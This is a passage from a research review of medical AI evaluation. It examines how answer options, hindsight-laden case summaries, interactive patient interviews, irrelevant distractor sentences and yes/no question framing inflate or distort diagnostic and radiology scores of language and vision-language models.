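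For large models from 2025 and 2026, the options add between 2 and about 30 points. GPT-5.6 Luna's loss of 24 points is probably too high an estimate of what the options add to its knowledge score, because some of the questions needed their options and the model also wrote less without them. The 4 to 5 points in *ReMedQA* are probably too low, because the grader could see the options. To measure the effect on its own model, a company has to test it with and without the options, with the same amount of reasoning, on questions that work without them.

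### Does a cue release knowledge or narrow the choice?

Answer options could help a model in two ways. They might help it recall an answer that it has stored but fails to produce, or they might let it make a better guess about something it doesn't know. Without a hint, the model might still recall a stored answer, perhaps if allowed to reason for longer, but it has nothing to recall if it doesn't know the answer.

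The first-token experiment by Sok and colleagues, published in October 2026, separates the two well because its cue is small. Supplying the first token raised the share of Gemma-3 27B's answers that matched the key exactly from 43.7% to 56.0%. Smaller models gained more, with Gemma-3 1B rising from 10.5% to 30.7%. All the models tested date from 2024 and 2025, so nobody knows whether the best models of late 2026 gain as much.

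Part of that rise is trivial, because the first token was the whole answer for about 15% of the questions under Gemma's tokenizer. With those questions removed and a language model grading the answers, Gemma-3 27B still gained nearly 13 points. The cue corrected 45% of its errors but made 5% of its correct answers wrong, so even a true hint causes a little negative cueing. A plausible but wrong first token lowered the accuracy of two Llama models by 7 to 15 points.

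To find out where the gain comes from, Sok and colleagues took a model's most probable first tokens, enough to cover 95% of the probability, and had the model complete each one. They counted a question as solved if any of the completions was right. They call this an oracle because it needs the answer key to pick out the right completion. Its score is the highest the model could get by choosing among these completions.

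In 43% of the errors made by Llama 3.1 8B, the right opening was among those candidates. The cue corrected 54% of these errors and the oracle 63%. The model had already proposed the start of the right answer but chose another, so the cue mostly helped it choose among its existing candidates. In the other 57% of errors, the right opening was not among the candidates. The oracle corrected 25% of these, sometimes by reaching a right answer through different wording. The cue corrected 40%, so it must have contributed something that the model's own candidates lacked.

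A cue could help a model simply by narrowing the possible answers. Someone who learns that the host city of the 1900 Olympics starts with "P" can guess Paris without remembering anything about 1900. To test for this, Sok and colleagues paired questions that called for the same type of answer, such as two questions about places, and swapped their cues. Each model then received one correct and one incorrect opening for the same question, having assigned the two about equal probability beforehand. A model with no information about the answer should continue both with equal confidence.

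Four models continued the correct opening more confidently in 60% to 67% of cases, where chance is 50%. The correction for guessing is more suitable here than in an exam, because there is only one wrong candidate, so a model can't rule out some wrong options and guess among the rest. The correction implies that the models recognised the correct opening in 20% to 33% of cases and guessed in the others. The true share could be higher, since confidence is a noisy sign of knowledge. The models therefore contained some of the answers even to questions for which their own candidates didn't include the correct opening.

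The results were more optimistic when Sok and colleagues let the two Llama models reason through each question 16 times without any cue. The 8-billion-parameter model got at least one right answer for 77% of the errors that the cue had corrected, compared with 59% of all errors. For the 70-billion-parameter model, the figures were 62% and 47%. Some right answers in 16 attempts could be lucky guesses, so not every success shows stored knowledge, but the models were clearly more likely to reach the answer by themselves when the cue had corrected their error.

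Exam options give a model far more help than the first token of an answer does, because they include the whole answer alongside three alternatives. They can help the model recall the answer or guess it, and the Glianorex scores show how well models can guess when they have nothing to recall. A model used without options gets neither kind of help. Longer reasoning may recover some of the stored answers, but a user who receives 16 different attempts still has to work out which one to believe.

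## How much of the diagnosis does a written case give away?

An exam question without answer options still contains the patient's case, which can itself contain strong hints. Gemini 3 Pro lost only 2 points when Bajwa and colleagues removed the options, probably in part because the case writers had already picked out the facts that mattered.

The writer of a clinical vignette usually starts from the diagnosis. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) did this in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, which used ten cases in a trial at Oxford. They chose common conditions and drafted the cases from British clinical guidance. Three doctors then revised each text until they agreed that the best course of action was unambiguous. Four other doctors read the finished cases without knowing the intended answers, and their lists of possible diagnoses included the intended condition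 in all ten cases. This is a careful way to make a fair test, but real patients' symptoms may not point to a particular condition.

Other benchmarks start from hospital discharge summaries, which their builders often have a language model turn into cases. A doctor writes the summary when the patient leaves, and by then knows what was wrong. *Where Does Hindsight Enter Clinical Agent Benchmarks?* (Zhu, Li and Mao, 2026) illustrates the effect of this hindsight with an invented patient, a 68-year-old woman. The record from her arrival lists weakness, a fast pulse, low blood pressure, and a history of hypertension and osteoarthritis. A summary written after her stay describes two days of black, tarry stools, lightheadedness on standing, and daily ibuprofen for knee pain.

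Both texts are accurate, and neither names the diagnosis, which is bleeding in the gut. But the writer of the summary chose to mention the ibuprofen, which can cause such bleeding, leave out the hypertension, and put the stools first. The wording is also a hint, because textbooks describe this symptom as "black, tarry" stools, while the patient might have said only that her stomach was upset.

### Three ways for hindsight to get in

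In an audit called HindAudit, Zhu and colleagues examined benchmarks for diagnostic agents, which are models that read a short case, order tests, receive the results and then commit to a diagnosis. Agents often order tests that the hospital never ran, so the benchmark builders use another model, a simulator, to make up plausible results.

Hindsight can reach the agent in three ways. The builders usually give the simulator the final diagnosis, so the results it invents may point to the answer. They also give it the history from the discharge summary, which could have the same effect even with the diagnosis removed. Finally, they write the agent's case text from the same notes.

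Zhu and colleagues measured the three channels in 27,489 emergency admissions from MIMIC-IV, a database of records from a Boston hospital. They kept one admission per patient and only the 50 most frequent diagnosis categories, leaving out injuries and mental disorders.

To test whether simulated laboratory results give away the diagnosis, the researchers trained statistical classifiers to recover it from real results, then ran them on simulated ones. The diagnosis was harder to recover from the simulated results in every setting, whereas a leak should have made it easier. Telling a simulator the diagnosis raised the classifiers' accuracy by at most 1.4 percentage points. When the simulator was an ordinary language model with instructions, its results kept only 16% to 62% of the diagnostic information in the real ones, depending on the model and the classifier.

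The one possible exception was in eight conditions that doctors usually diagnose from blood and urine tests. There, the stronger of two agents scored 4 points higher when the simulator had the full record and the diagnosis than when it had only the patient's sex and complaint. The fully informed simulator may have made patients more typical of their disease. When a real result was unexpectedly normal for the disease, it substituted the expected abnormal result 61% of the time, compared with 39% for the simulator that had only sex and complaint. Zhu and colleagues chose these eight conditions after the main agent test had shown no effect, so the result needs further testing before it can be treated as a finding. They also simulated only laboratory results, which leave far less room for suggestive wording than a made-up scan report.

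The case text mattered much more. Four openly available models read four versions of the same 1,053 cases and chose a diagnosis from the 50 categories:

| Version of the case | What it contains | Mean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Complaint only | Sex and main complaint | 25.2% |
| Arrival record | The same, plus vital signs, pain score, urgency rating, allergies, earlier illnesses and family history | 25.4% |
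| Benchmark-style summary | A model's summary of the time before admission, screened for the diagnosis | 39.7% |
| Discharge history | The account of the illness in the discharge summary | 45.3% |

Compared with the arrival record, the hint gain is about 14 points for the summary and 20 for the discharge history.

Mentions of the diagnosis in the summaries don't appear to explain the gaps in scores between the four versions. When Zhu and colleagues deleted diagnosis words from all four, every score fell by 3 to 5 points, but the gaps stayed the same. Benchmark builders screen for such words, and the screening rejected 34.6% of the summaries, but almost half of those that passed still contained one.

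Another possibility is that models read prose better than lists of vital signs. To test this, Zhu and colleagues had the same model that wrote the summaries rewrite the arrival record as a narrative, using the same instructions. That added only 1.5 points.

The comparison of case texts began as an exploratory analysis, after the planned tests of the simulators had found no leakage. Exploratory results often don't recur in new data, so Zhu and colleagues registered a replication, writing down the models, the prompt and the pass mark before running it. To pass, both gaps had to be statistically clear and at least 5 points wide. On 1,091 other patients, they were 11.1 and 18.1 points. These patients came from the same hospital, so the replication doesn't show whether the gaps would appear in records written elsewhere.

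### Why "melena" is nearly an answer

Melena is the medical word for black, tarry stools, which get their colour from digested blood. A list of diagnosis names for gastrointestinal bleeding won't include the word, but a model can reach that diagnosis from it with almost no other information about the patient.

Zhu and colleagues found many such words by training a simple classifier on the summaries. It only weighs words and two-word phrases and can't reason about a patient, yet it picked the right category 48.1% of the time, more often than any of the language models, though it had the advantage of learning from thousands of labelled cases from the same hospital. It gave heavy weight to "flatus" for a blocked bowel, "orthopnea" (breathlessness when lying flat) for heart failure, and "pleuritic" (chest pain that gets worse with breathing) for a clot in the lung. When the researchers deleted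 the diagnosis terms and all the words about tests, treatment, the hospital stay and medical history, the classifier still scored about 50%, some 14 points higher than it did from the main complaint.

Some of these words are in the record because a doctor already suspected a diagnosis. Few patients volunteer that they have stopped passing gas, but a doctor who suspects a blocked bowel asks about it and writes down the answer, whatever it is. The word "flatus" in the record therefore gives a model evidence that someone thought the question was worth asking, and deciding what to ask is a large part of diagnosis.

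The summary's benefit varied a lot between diagnoses. It raised accuracy by 48 points for intestinal obstruction, 45 for abdominal hernia and 34 for strokes caused by a blocked artery, all of which doctors typically confirm with a scan or a procedure. The summary didn't help for headache or for nausea and vomiting, where the complaint is nearly the same as the diagnosis. Each category had only 10 to 31 cases, so the individual figures are rough.

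### An upper bound

Hindsight could have added at most the 14 and 20 points, and probably added less. A doctor in the emergency department would also have asked about stools and painkillers. MIMIC-IV has no notes written by emergency physicians at the time, so the arrival record in HindAudit contains nothing about the current illness beyond the complaint. Part of the gap must therefore come from ordinary history-taking, which a test could fairly give a model, but measuring that part would require notes written at the bedside.

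The size of the gap also depended on how the prompt was worded. With different wording, one of the models gained 10 points from the summary instead of 15, and 7 from the discharge history instead of 21.

Zhu and colleagues tested small models, with 7 to 32 billion parameters, and ran them all on their own server to protect patient data. The models gained almost nothing from the vital signs and medical history, scoring no better with the arrival record than with the complaint alone. A leading model of late 2026 might make better use of that record, which would narrow the gap, but it might also make better use of the summary.

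The models also chose from a printed list of 50 categories, which is itself a hint. The list was the same for every version of the case, so it can't have created the gap. But it probably raised all four scores, and the gap might have been a different size if the answers had been open-ended.

Zhu and colleagues also tested six models as agents that could order up to eight examinations and receive the patient's real results. The largest model had 72 billion parameters. The agents averaged 30.7% with the arrival record, 37.9% with the summary and 43.2% with the discharge history. For the four models that took part in both experiments, the advantage of the summary was about half as large when they could order tests, presumably because a scan or a blood count can provide some of the same information.

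The six agents ranked almost the same with every version, except that two adjacent agents swapped places between the summary and the arrival record. As with answer options in doctors' exams, the help inflates the scores more than it changes the order. These six agents ranged from 7 to 72 billion parameters and were easy to tell apart, so the order may be unreliable for agents of similar strength.

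Researchers suspected this problem before anyone measured it. *Learning to Make Rare and Complex Diagnoses With Generative AI Assistance*, an earlier study of ChatGPT and similar models, warns that discharge summaries might still make a diagnosis obvious even with its name removed.

### Making the model ask

A tester can also withhold the facts until the model asks for them. Johri, Jeong and colleagues (2025), in *An evaluation framework for clinical use of large language models*, did this with 2,000 written cases, most of them from practice questions for the American licensing exam. In their test, CRAFT-MD, one language model plays a patient who knows the case and answers in everyday language. The model under test interviews this patient and then gives a diagnosis. Johri and colleagues ran every version with and without four answer options, so the results show how the two kinds of hint combine.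 These are the scores for GPT-4:

| What GPT-4 received | With four options | Without options |
|---|---|---|
| The written case | 82.0% | 48.6% |
| A conversation with the patient | 62.7% | 26.4% |
| A written summary of that conversation | 66.9% | 27.2% |
| The patient's opening description only | 52.0% | 13.3% |

GPT-4 scored 82% on exam-style questions but only 26% when it had to find the facts and name the disease by itself. Removing the answer options lowered the score by 33 points, and replacing the written case with a conversation lowered it by another 22.

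In the bottom row, GPT-4 had only the patient's opening description to work from. It was right in more than half of the cases when it was also given the answer options, but in only about one in eight without them.

Most of the accuracy GPT-4 lost in conversations was probably due to facts it never obtained. Summaries that collected the facts from a conversation into one paragraph restored only 4 of the 19 points lost with answer options, and less than 1 of the 22 lost without them. They should have restored most of the lost points if GPT-4 had obtained all the important facts but failed to put them together because they were scattered over many turns. *A Multi-AI Agent Framework for Interactive Neurosurgical Education and Evaluation*, an independent repeat with neurosurgery board questions, also found that accuracy fell when a conversation replaced the written case.

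Newer models have the same difficulty. Chiu, Pitis and van der Schaar (2025), in *Simulating Viva Voce Examinations to Evaluate Clinical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, gave six models from 2025 the same cases in two ways. Gemini 2.5 Pro's top diagnosis was exactly right 69% of the time when it received all the information at once, but 35% of the time when it had to question the patient, request examinations and order tests. OpenAI's o4-mini fell from 63% to 32% and DeepSeek R1 from 61% to 23%. In each case, DeepSeek R1 made only about two bedside enquiries and ordered one or two tests before diagnosing.

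The questions a model fails to ask can matter more than how well it reasons. In *MedDialBench (2026)*, models interview simulated patients who hide or invent symptoms. One patient with haemophilia conceals his bruising, his swollen joints and his family history, and the models diagnose bleeding after a tooth extraction, a sensible reading of what they were told. Another patient has a dangerous reaction to haloperidol, an antipsychotic drug, but describes symptoms of meningitis. Claude asked about medication, learned of the haloperidol and got the diagnosis right, while GPT-5.4 and Gemini never asked. An ordinary written case would have mentioned the haloperidol, so the models would not have needed to ask.

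### Real records and hard cases

Hager, Jungmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation and mitigation of the limitations of large language models*, ran a similar comparison on the records of 2,400 real patients with abdominal pain. Each patient had appendicitis, pancreatitis, or an inflamed gallbladder or colon. Three models based on Llama 2, released in 2023, diagnosed 59% to 68% of the patients correctly when given all the relevant information. When the models had to request examinations, blood tests and scans, accuracy fell by 11 to 13 percentage points.

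That loss is smaller than in the simulated interviews, and the information the models started with may explain part of the difference. Hager and colleagues masked the names of the four diseases and removed the radiologists' conclusions, but they began every case with the history of the present illness from the discharge summary, the same kind of text that raised scores most in HindAudit. The models also didn't have to reject or filter anything at that stage, because a doctor had already turned the patient's story into a history. Hager and colleagues could supply only results that existed in the record, so refusing a model's request for a test could reveal that the patient's doctors had not thought the test worth doing.

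The study also shows that more facts don't always help. Llama 2 Chat diagnosed inflamed gallbladders 18.5 points more often when it received only the history and the scan reports than when it received everything. Removing normal laboratory results also generally improved accuracy. A vignette writer makes this kind of selection, so a written case can help a model both by including the decisive facts and by leaving out the rest. Newer models handle long inputs much better than Llama 2 did, so leaving facts out probably helps them less.

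*Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025), from Microsoft, reports the best results from a test of this kind. It turned 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* into step-by-step encounters. The model starts with two or three sentences about the patient. A gatekeeper, another language model that has the full case and the diagnosis, reveals a finding only in response to a specific request. OpenAI's o3 diagnosed 78.6% of the cases correctly. A system that had o3 play a panel of five doctors, one of whom challenges the leading diagnosis, reached up to 85.5%. Twenty-one physicians averaged 19.9% on the 56 most recent cases.

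In one case, a patient in hospital for alcohol withdrawal had drunk hand sanitiser. Without the panel, o3 suspected an antibiotic, ordered a brain scan and other expensive tests, and got the diagnosis wrong. The panel considered poisons a patient could find in a hospital and asked about hand sanitiser, and the patient admitted drinking it.

So a model can still score well when it has to ask for the facts. The result may differ from the interviews by Chiu and colleagues partly because o3 investigated far more. Its tests cost an average of $7,850 per patient, compared with $2,963 for the physicians, and models that spent more tended to be right more often. The marking also differed. Nori and colleagues accepted an answer if the patient's treatment would have stayed largely the same, while the figures from Chiu and colleagues count only answers that match the diagnosis code. Nori and colleagues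 don't report how o3 does with the complete case, so the hint gain in their test is unknown.

Nori and colleagues' cases still contain hints. One patient's opening summary mentions that the hospital was in Argentina and gives the proportion of red cells in his blood, and the writer probably had a reason to include both. Every patient has a disease worth publishing, which gives the model a reason to keep looking. The cases include no healthy patients as controls, so the researchers could not measure false alarms. The physicians were generalists without access to search engines or colleagues, so their 19.9% accuracy is a poor guide to what a hospital would achieve.

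Nori and colleagues found and removed one hint that is easy to overlook. At first, the gatekeeper answered "Not Available" when the published case didn't include a requested test, which hinted to the model that it was on the wrong track. They had the gatekeeper invent a plausible result instead. Physicians who reviewed 508 of its answers found none that leaked the diagnosis, but such a review might not reveal the drift towards typical patients that Zhu and colleagues suspect.

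### When a person describes the problem

In all these tests, a computer program supplies the facts, whereas Bean and colleagues used people. They gave 1,298 members of the British public the ten written cases and asked them to imagine being the patient. Participants had to decide what kind of care they needed, from staying at home to calling an ambulance, and name the medical conditions behind their choice. Some could consult one of three language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+), and the rest used whatever they would normally use, mostly a search engine or a health website.

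When the models received the complete text, they named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time and chose the right level of care 56.3% of the time. People who consulted the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right level of care in fewer than 44.2%. They were no better than the control group at choosing the level of care and worse at naming relevant conditions.

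Only part of the 60-point difference can be counted as a hint gain. Bean and colleagues also searched the conversations and found that the models mentioned a relevant condition in 66% to 73% of them, or about 69% on average. The score therefore fell from 95% with the full text to about 69% in the conversations, and then to under 34.5% in people's final answers.

Lost hints can explain only the 26-point drop from 95% to 69%. The complete case gave the model every relevant symptom, and the participants often didn't. In 16 of 30 conversations that Bean and colleagues read closely, the opening message contained only part of the necessary information, and the person mentioned further symptoms later in just 7 of those 16. But this drop has other causes too. Some people asked narrow questions, such as whether stress could be to blame, while the models working alone had to name the relevant conditions.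 The models also misinterpreted some messages. Two people described a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, and one was told to go to hospital while the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

The remaining drop of at least 34 points is a communication failure. The right condition usually came up in the conversation, but the person left it out of the final answer. This is understandable, since the models suggested an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation and only about a third of those were correct. Changing the hints in the case would not reveal this problem, because it arises after the model has answered.

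The trial also casts some doubt on tests with simulated patients. When Bean and colleagues replaced the participants with language models, the simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than people did, and they did well on different cases. Simulated patients presumably give clear, complete answers to questions, so CRAFT-MD and similar tests may still overestimate how well a model would do with the public.

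The three models were from 2024, and newer ones may ask better questions. The participants had an advantage over real patients, because a doctor had already written down their symptoms. But someone who is actually ill can answer questions that no written case anticipates.

### Adding details that don't matter

If readers of vignettes expect every sentence to be there for a reason, an irrelevant sentence should mislead them. Vishwanath, Alyakin and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Medical large language models are easily distracted* by adding such a sentence to exam questions. In one question, a man smells of alcohol, slurs his speech and walks unsteadily. The added sentence says that his aunt has a friend who carries candy because of low blood sugar, and GPT-4o concluded that the man had low blood sugar.

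In another case, a boy with a urinary infection jokes that the plot of a mystery novel is as twisted as single-stranded DNA. GPT-4o chose the virus with single-stranded DNA, even though it noted that this virus doesn't typically cause such infections. "The hint about 'single-stranded DNA' is crucial," it wrote. It treated the case as a puzzle with planted clues, which is reasonable for an exam question but a bad way to read a patient's record.

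The added sentences lowered accuracy by up to 17.9%. Commercial models lost about 4% on average and general-purpose open ones about 11%. Telling the models to ignore irrelevant information made no significant difference. *Evaluating the performance and fragility of large language models (2025)* reports a similar split on neurosurgery questions, where commercial models lost 1.4% to 6.7% and open ones lost 5.6% to 20.4%.

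In *EXCISE*, Hong, Son and colleagues (2026) made the sentences more misleading by having a model write many candidates for each wrong option and keeping the most effective one. Nine open models lost between 19 and 32 points. Four models that averaged about 65% on the plain questions fell to 41% with a sentence that suggested a wrong option. When the added sentence suggested the correct option instead, their average rose to 78.5%, a gain of about 14 points from a remark with no medical relevance.

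A truthful record can also contain such cues. Family history is legitimate evidence, but it can include the name of the diagnosis. Liao, Deng and Ren (2026), in *Auditing Evidence Use in Medical LLM Diagnosis*, removed a family history of myasthenia gravis, which causes muscle weakness, from the case of a patient who had the disease. One open model then no longer ranked myasthenia gravis first.

These experiments exaggerate the danger of ordinary irrelevant text, because the added sentences were built from the wrong answers. *Medical Context Distorts Decisions in Clinical Vision Language Models (2026)* used a more realistic test, adding up to five old reports about other parts of the body to a chest X-ray, as a hospital's software might. Accuracy fell from 0.85 to 0.71 for MedGemma 1.5, an open medical model, but only from 0.84 to 0.80 for its predecessor. The leading commercial models were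 the least affected. For them, irrelevant text in a complete record is probably a smaller problem than a decisive fact that is missing because nobody has asked about it.

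## Does a model report the findings it confirms when asked?

Most of the hints in an image test are in the request, because no writer has picked out the facts in an X-ray as one does in a written case. With the same chest X-ray, a tester can tell a model "Describe all findings" or ask it "Is there a pneumothorax?" (air around the lung, which can make it collapse).

*HalluCXR* (Wang and Li, 2026) tested six models on 856 chest X-rays with three separate requests: describe all visible findings, answer a yes-or-no question about one named finding, and list the diseases that could explain the image. A program then compared each output with labels for 12 findings, taken from the radiologists' reports, to find any the model had invented or omitted.

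The five models that write text made errors in 82% to 97% of their open descriptions, but in only 21% to 65% of their answers to questions that named a finding. Wang and Li call yes-or-no questions "the most cost-effective first-line defense" wherever a hospital's workflow allows them.

### Fewer errors without better detection

The correct answer was yes for 79% of the named-finding questions, so a model that always answered yes, without using the image, would be wrong on only 21% of them. Gemini 3 Flash had an error rate of 20.8%, and LLaVA-NeXT had 20.9%. If the shares of yes and no had been reversed, always answering yes would have given an error rate of 79%.

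Balanced accuracy removes this advantage by weighting the two kinds of question equally:

$$\text{balanced accuracy} = \frac{\text{hit rate} + (1 - \text{false-alarm rate})}{2}$$

A model that always answers yes has a hit rate and a false-alarm rate of both 100%, so it scores 50%. A model that always answers no, or answers at random, also scores 50%.

| Model | Open descriptions with an error | Named-finding answers with an error | Balanced accuracy on named findings |
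|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 95.7% | 20.8% | 52.7% |
| LLaVA-NeXT | 81.7% | 20.9% | 50.0% |
| GPT-5.1 | 86.9% | 29.8% | 74.2% |
| Qwen2-VL | 83.2% | 65.0% | 54.8% |

The two models with the fewest errors distinguished present findings from absent ones at or near chance. GPT-5.1 made more errors than either but was much better at telling them apart. Qwen2-VL usually answered no, so it confirmed only 20.8% of the findings that were present.

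Even GPT-5.1's 74% may overstate how well it identifies specific findings. Of the 856 X-rays, 153 showed none of the 12 findings, so the correct answer to any question about them was no. These X-rays account for roughly 85% of the "no" questions. A model that could only tell normal X-rays from abnormal ones could score over 90%.

The open descriptions had a different disadvantage, because each could be wrong about any of 12 findings instead of just one. If a model is right about each finding 90% of the time, independently of the others, it will make an error in 10% of its yes-or-no answers but at least one error in 72% of its descriptions (1 − 0.9¹²), although its ability is the same in both. GPT-5.1's descriptions were also about six times as long as its answers to the questions, which gave it more chances to make things up.

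Preferring yes-or-no questions is reasonable advice for a doctor who already has one specific question, if someone has checked the model's balanced accuracy. The advice is much weaker for reading an X-ray from scratch, because someone would have to ask about every finding, and a model that says yes by default would report 12 abnormalities on a normal X-ray.

Wang and Li don't report how often the models mention, say, a pneumothorax in an open description compared with how often they confirm the same pneumothorax when asked. They give omission rates pooled over all models and requests, which were 71% for pneumothorax and 75% for fractures. Only 21 images showed a pneumothorax and 18 a fracture. The pooling may also make the rates too high. Wang and Li count 3,511 omissions in answers to questions that named a finding, which is more than the models could have made by wrongly answering no, so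 the total must include findings the question hadn't asked about.

### Yes-bias and no-bias

Yes-bias is a tendency to say yes whatever the image shows. Erickson and Salehi (2026) report the most extreme recent example in *Zero-shot evaluation of open vision-language models as System 1 decision models*. They asked Qwen3.8-27B about 18 possible findings on each of 100 chest CT scans. On average 17% of the findings were present, but the model said yes to 88% of the questions. Its accuracy was 28%, whereas always saying no would have scored 83%.

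The procedure explains some of this bias. Erickson and Salehi showed the model one slice of the scan at a time, about 48 per patient, and kept the most confident yes, so a false alarm on one slice was enough to produce a wrong yes for the patient. The model also had to answer with a single letter, without reasoning first. But the bias remained when each patient had only one image. The model said yes to 65% of questions about tubes and lines on chest X-rays, although only 13% of the labels applied.

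When the model read the radiologists' written reports instead of the images, it answered yes to 22% of the questions, close to the 20% where the finding was present. So it had no general preference for yes, but seems to have answered yes when it couldn't work out the answer from the image.

Erickson and Salehi also tested Clef, a version of the same model that was fine-tuned to choose among fixed options. On the X-rays with tubes and lines, Clef answered yes to only 3% of the questions. Its accuracy was higher than the original's (87% vs. 46%), but its balanced accuracy was lower (about 55% vs. 66%). Clef got most questions right because most of the correct answers were no, and it never reported any of the five rarest labels.

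Other models have shown similar biases:

- In *Zero-shot multimodal large language models underperform a domain-trained CNN baseline*, GPT-4o reported a fracture in 427 of 500 children with a broken wrist and in 428 of 500 without one.
- In *Multimodal Large Language Models for Cystoscopic Image Interpretation and Bladder Lesion Classification*, Gemini 2.5 Pro caught 99.7% of bladder lesions but recognised only 10.3% of the images without a lesion as clear. Its accuracy was still 82%, because about four fifths of the images showed a lesion. OpenAI's o3 did far better on the same images, with 92% and 73%.
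- In *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026), half of the findings were present, but two models said yes to only 8.9% and 14.7% of the questions.

Naming the finding in the question can make a model look better or worse than it is. If most of the findings asked about are present, a model biased towards answering yes will score too high, and one biased towards answering no will score too low.

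### Answering without the image

A model that says yes by default doesn't need the image to answer. In *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*, Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026) gave eight systems 2,548 yes-or-no questions about chest X-rays. Two of the systems received only the text. One of these, MedGemma-27B-text, scored 55.3%, higher than two models that had the X-rays.

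The text-only model scored 91.8% on the 452 questions from a collection in which every named finding was present, 4.5 points higher than Gemma-4-26B, the most accurate model overall among those given images. The text-only model answered yes to 93% of the questions about findings, so it scored well when the correct answer was yes. On questions whose correct answers were 46% yes and 54% no, it scored 46.4%, and its balanced accuracy on all the questions about findings was at chance.

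Lotfinia and colleagues then kept each question but swapped in another patient's X-ray for which the right answer was the opposite. LLaVA-Med-7B, which said yes to everything, kept all of its answers. The four systems that did use the image changed only 48% to 60% of their previously correct answers, so the 40% to 52% they kept were now wrong.

In another test, the researchers blacked out the area where a radiologist had marked the finding. The three text-writing models that used the image then changed only 18% to 34% of their correct yes answers. The finding could sometimes still be visible, because some findings extend beyond the marked area and some X-rays had a second marked area that was not blacked out. Even so, a correct yes is weak evidence that the model detected the finding the radiologist marked. On a balanced set of 200 cases, two radiologists scored 86% and 82%, while the systems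 scored between 50% and 73%.

The text of a question can also give away much more than the name of a finding. *Assessing accuracy and legitimacy of multimodal large language models* covers 233 questions from the Japanese radiology board exam, all with images. The best model, o3, got 72% right with the images and 67% without them. The images added only 5 points, so the 72% score is a poor measure of how well o3 reads them.

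Test builders can prevent this. *RadImageNet-VQA* (Butsanets, Corbière and colleagues, 2025) has 9,000 questions about 1,000 CT and MRI images, and the incorrect options for each disease question are diseases of the same body part. When models answered without the images, their accuracy fell to 25% on the multiple-choice questions, the rate expected from guessing, and to between 2% and 10% on the open-ended ones.

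### The same image, with closed and open questions

RadImageNet-VQA also allows a rough comparison between confirming a finding and naming it. Each image comes with a yes-or-no question about a disease that is present, another about a disease that is absent, and an open-ended question such as "What abnormality is present in this scan?"

InternVL3.5-14B, a general-purpose model, was right on 86.7% of the questions where the answer was yes, but on only 11.7% of the open-ended questions. Yes-bias must account for a good part of this apparent 75-point hint gain, because the model was right on just 33.7% of the questions where the answer was no. MedGemma-4B, a medical model with much less yes-bias, got 54.2% of the "yes" questions and 77.4% of the "no" questions right. Although it scored lower than InternVL3.5-14B on the "yes" questions, it was better at naming diseases, with the highest open-ended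 score of all 12 models (30.6%).

The open-ended questions are harder for reasons unrelated to whether the model notices the finding. The model has to find the right name among 97 categories, some as specific as a torn ligament in the midfoot, and another language model decides whether the answer matches. Two human reviewers agreed with that judge on 81% and 77% of the disease answers they checked.

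These questions also contain hints. "What abnormality is present?" implies that there is one, which was misleading for the 28% of images that were normal. The medical models seem prone to answering as if an abnormality is present even without such a cue. When Butsanets and colleagues added the option "no pathology seen" to every multiple-choice question about disease, MedGemma fell from 60.9% to 50.2% and Lingshu-7B from 59.2% to 49.1%, while two general-purpose models improved slightly.

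A third kind of question asked only whether the image was abnormal. InternVL3.5-14B scored highest, at 74.4%, barely above the 71.9% it would have scored by always answering yes. GPT-5 scored 27.5%, almost exactly what it would have scored by always answering no. Butsanets and colleagues suspect that safety training makes GPT-5 less likely to call an image abnormal.

The wording of a question mattered too. On absent diseases, GPT-5 was right 74% of the time when asked "Are there signs of" the disease, and 8% when asked "Is there evidence of" it. A bias toward yes can't easily explain the gap, because GPT-5 didn't say yes noticeably more often to the second wording when the disease was present. The scoring program looked for the word "yes" or "no", so GPT-5 may have phrased its answers differently. The images also differed between the two wordings. *HalluCXR* used "Is there evidence of" for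 all its named-finding questions, so its results could depend on that choice.

### The same finding, named and unnamed

In *Decompose and Describe*, Wang, Chang and colleagues (2026) made the comparison missing from *HalluCXR*, using CT scans. They asked five medical models about 18 findings on chest scans, one at a time ("is there" the finding, "yes or no"). They also asked the models to write a full report on each scan, and used a classifier to extract the same 18 findings from the text.

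All five models confirmed far more findings than they reported. HuluMed-7B had a hit rate of 87.2% when the question named the finding and 15.4% in its reports, a hint gain of 72 points. But it raised many more false alarms when asked about a finding than in its reports.

We can test whether naming the findings helped the model detect them by looking only at the extra alarms. For every 100 findings that were present, HuluMed-7B's reports contained about 29 alarms, of which 15 were correct. The questions produced about 261 alarms, of which 87 were correct. Naming the findings therefore added 232 alarms, of which 72 (31%) were correct. If the model had said yes at random, these extra alarms would have been correct only as often as the findings occur. Erickson and Salehi drew two samples from the same collection of scans, and the average finding was present in 17% of one and 20% of the other.

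| Model | Hit rate, finding named | Hit rate, free report | Alarms that were correct, finding named | Alarms that were correct, free report | Extra alarms that were correct (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RadSight-8B | 66.8% | 30.9% | 45.1% | 43.9% | 46% |
| HuluMed-7B | 87.2% | 15.4% | 33.4% | 52.5% | 31% |
| MedGemma-1.5-4B | 27.9% | 12.4% | 33.7% | 39.4% | 30% |
| Lingshu-7B | 59.3% | 5.4% | 27.5% | 28.6% | 27% |
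| CT-CHAT | 85.0% | 18.1% | 22.7% | 37.4% | 21% |

CT-CHAT's hint gain of 67 points is mostly a bias toward answering yes, because its extra alarms were hardly better than random ones. RadSight-8B's hit rate, by contrast, more than doubled when the question named the finding, and its alarms were correct just as often as before, so it could evidently detect many findings that it left out of its reports. The other three models are in between, with some real detection among many false alarms.

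These estimates are rough because the published figures average the 18 findings with equal weight, whether rare or common. The classifier may also have missed findings that a model described in unusual words, which would make the reports look worse than they were. The models are small, most with 4 to 8 billion parameters, and a leading model of late 2026 might report a larger share of the findings it can confirm.

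Part of the gap came from a lack of training in writing reports. After Wang and colleagues trained HuluMed-7B on real CT reports, its hit rate in free reports rose from 15.4% to 33.2%. Training it to list the abnormal findings before writing the report raised the hit rate to 42.9%, and having it go through the body region by region raised it to 48.6%. The share of reported findings that were correct also rose at each step, to 61.2%, so the higher hit rate didn't come just from reporting more findings. Fox and colleagues likewise found that models checked clinical notes better when they first wrote their own list.

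### Naming one finding can hide the others

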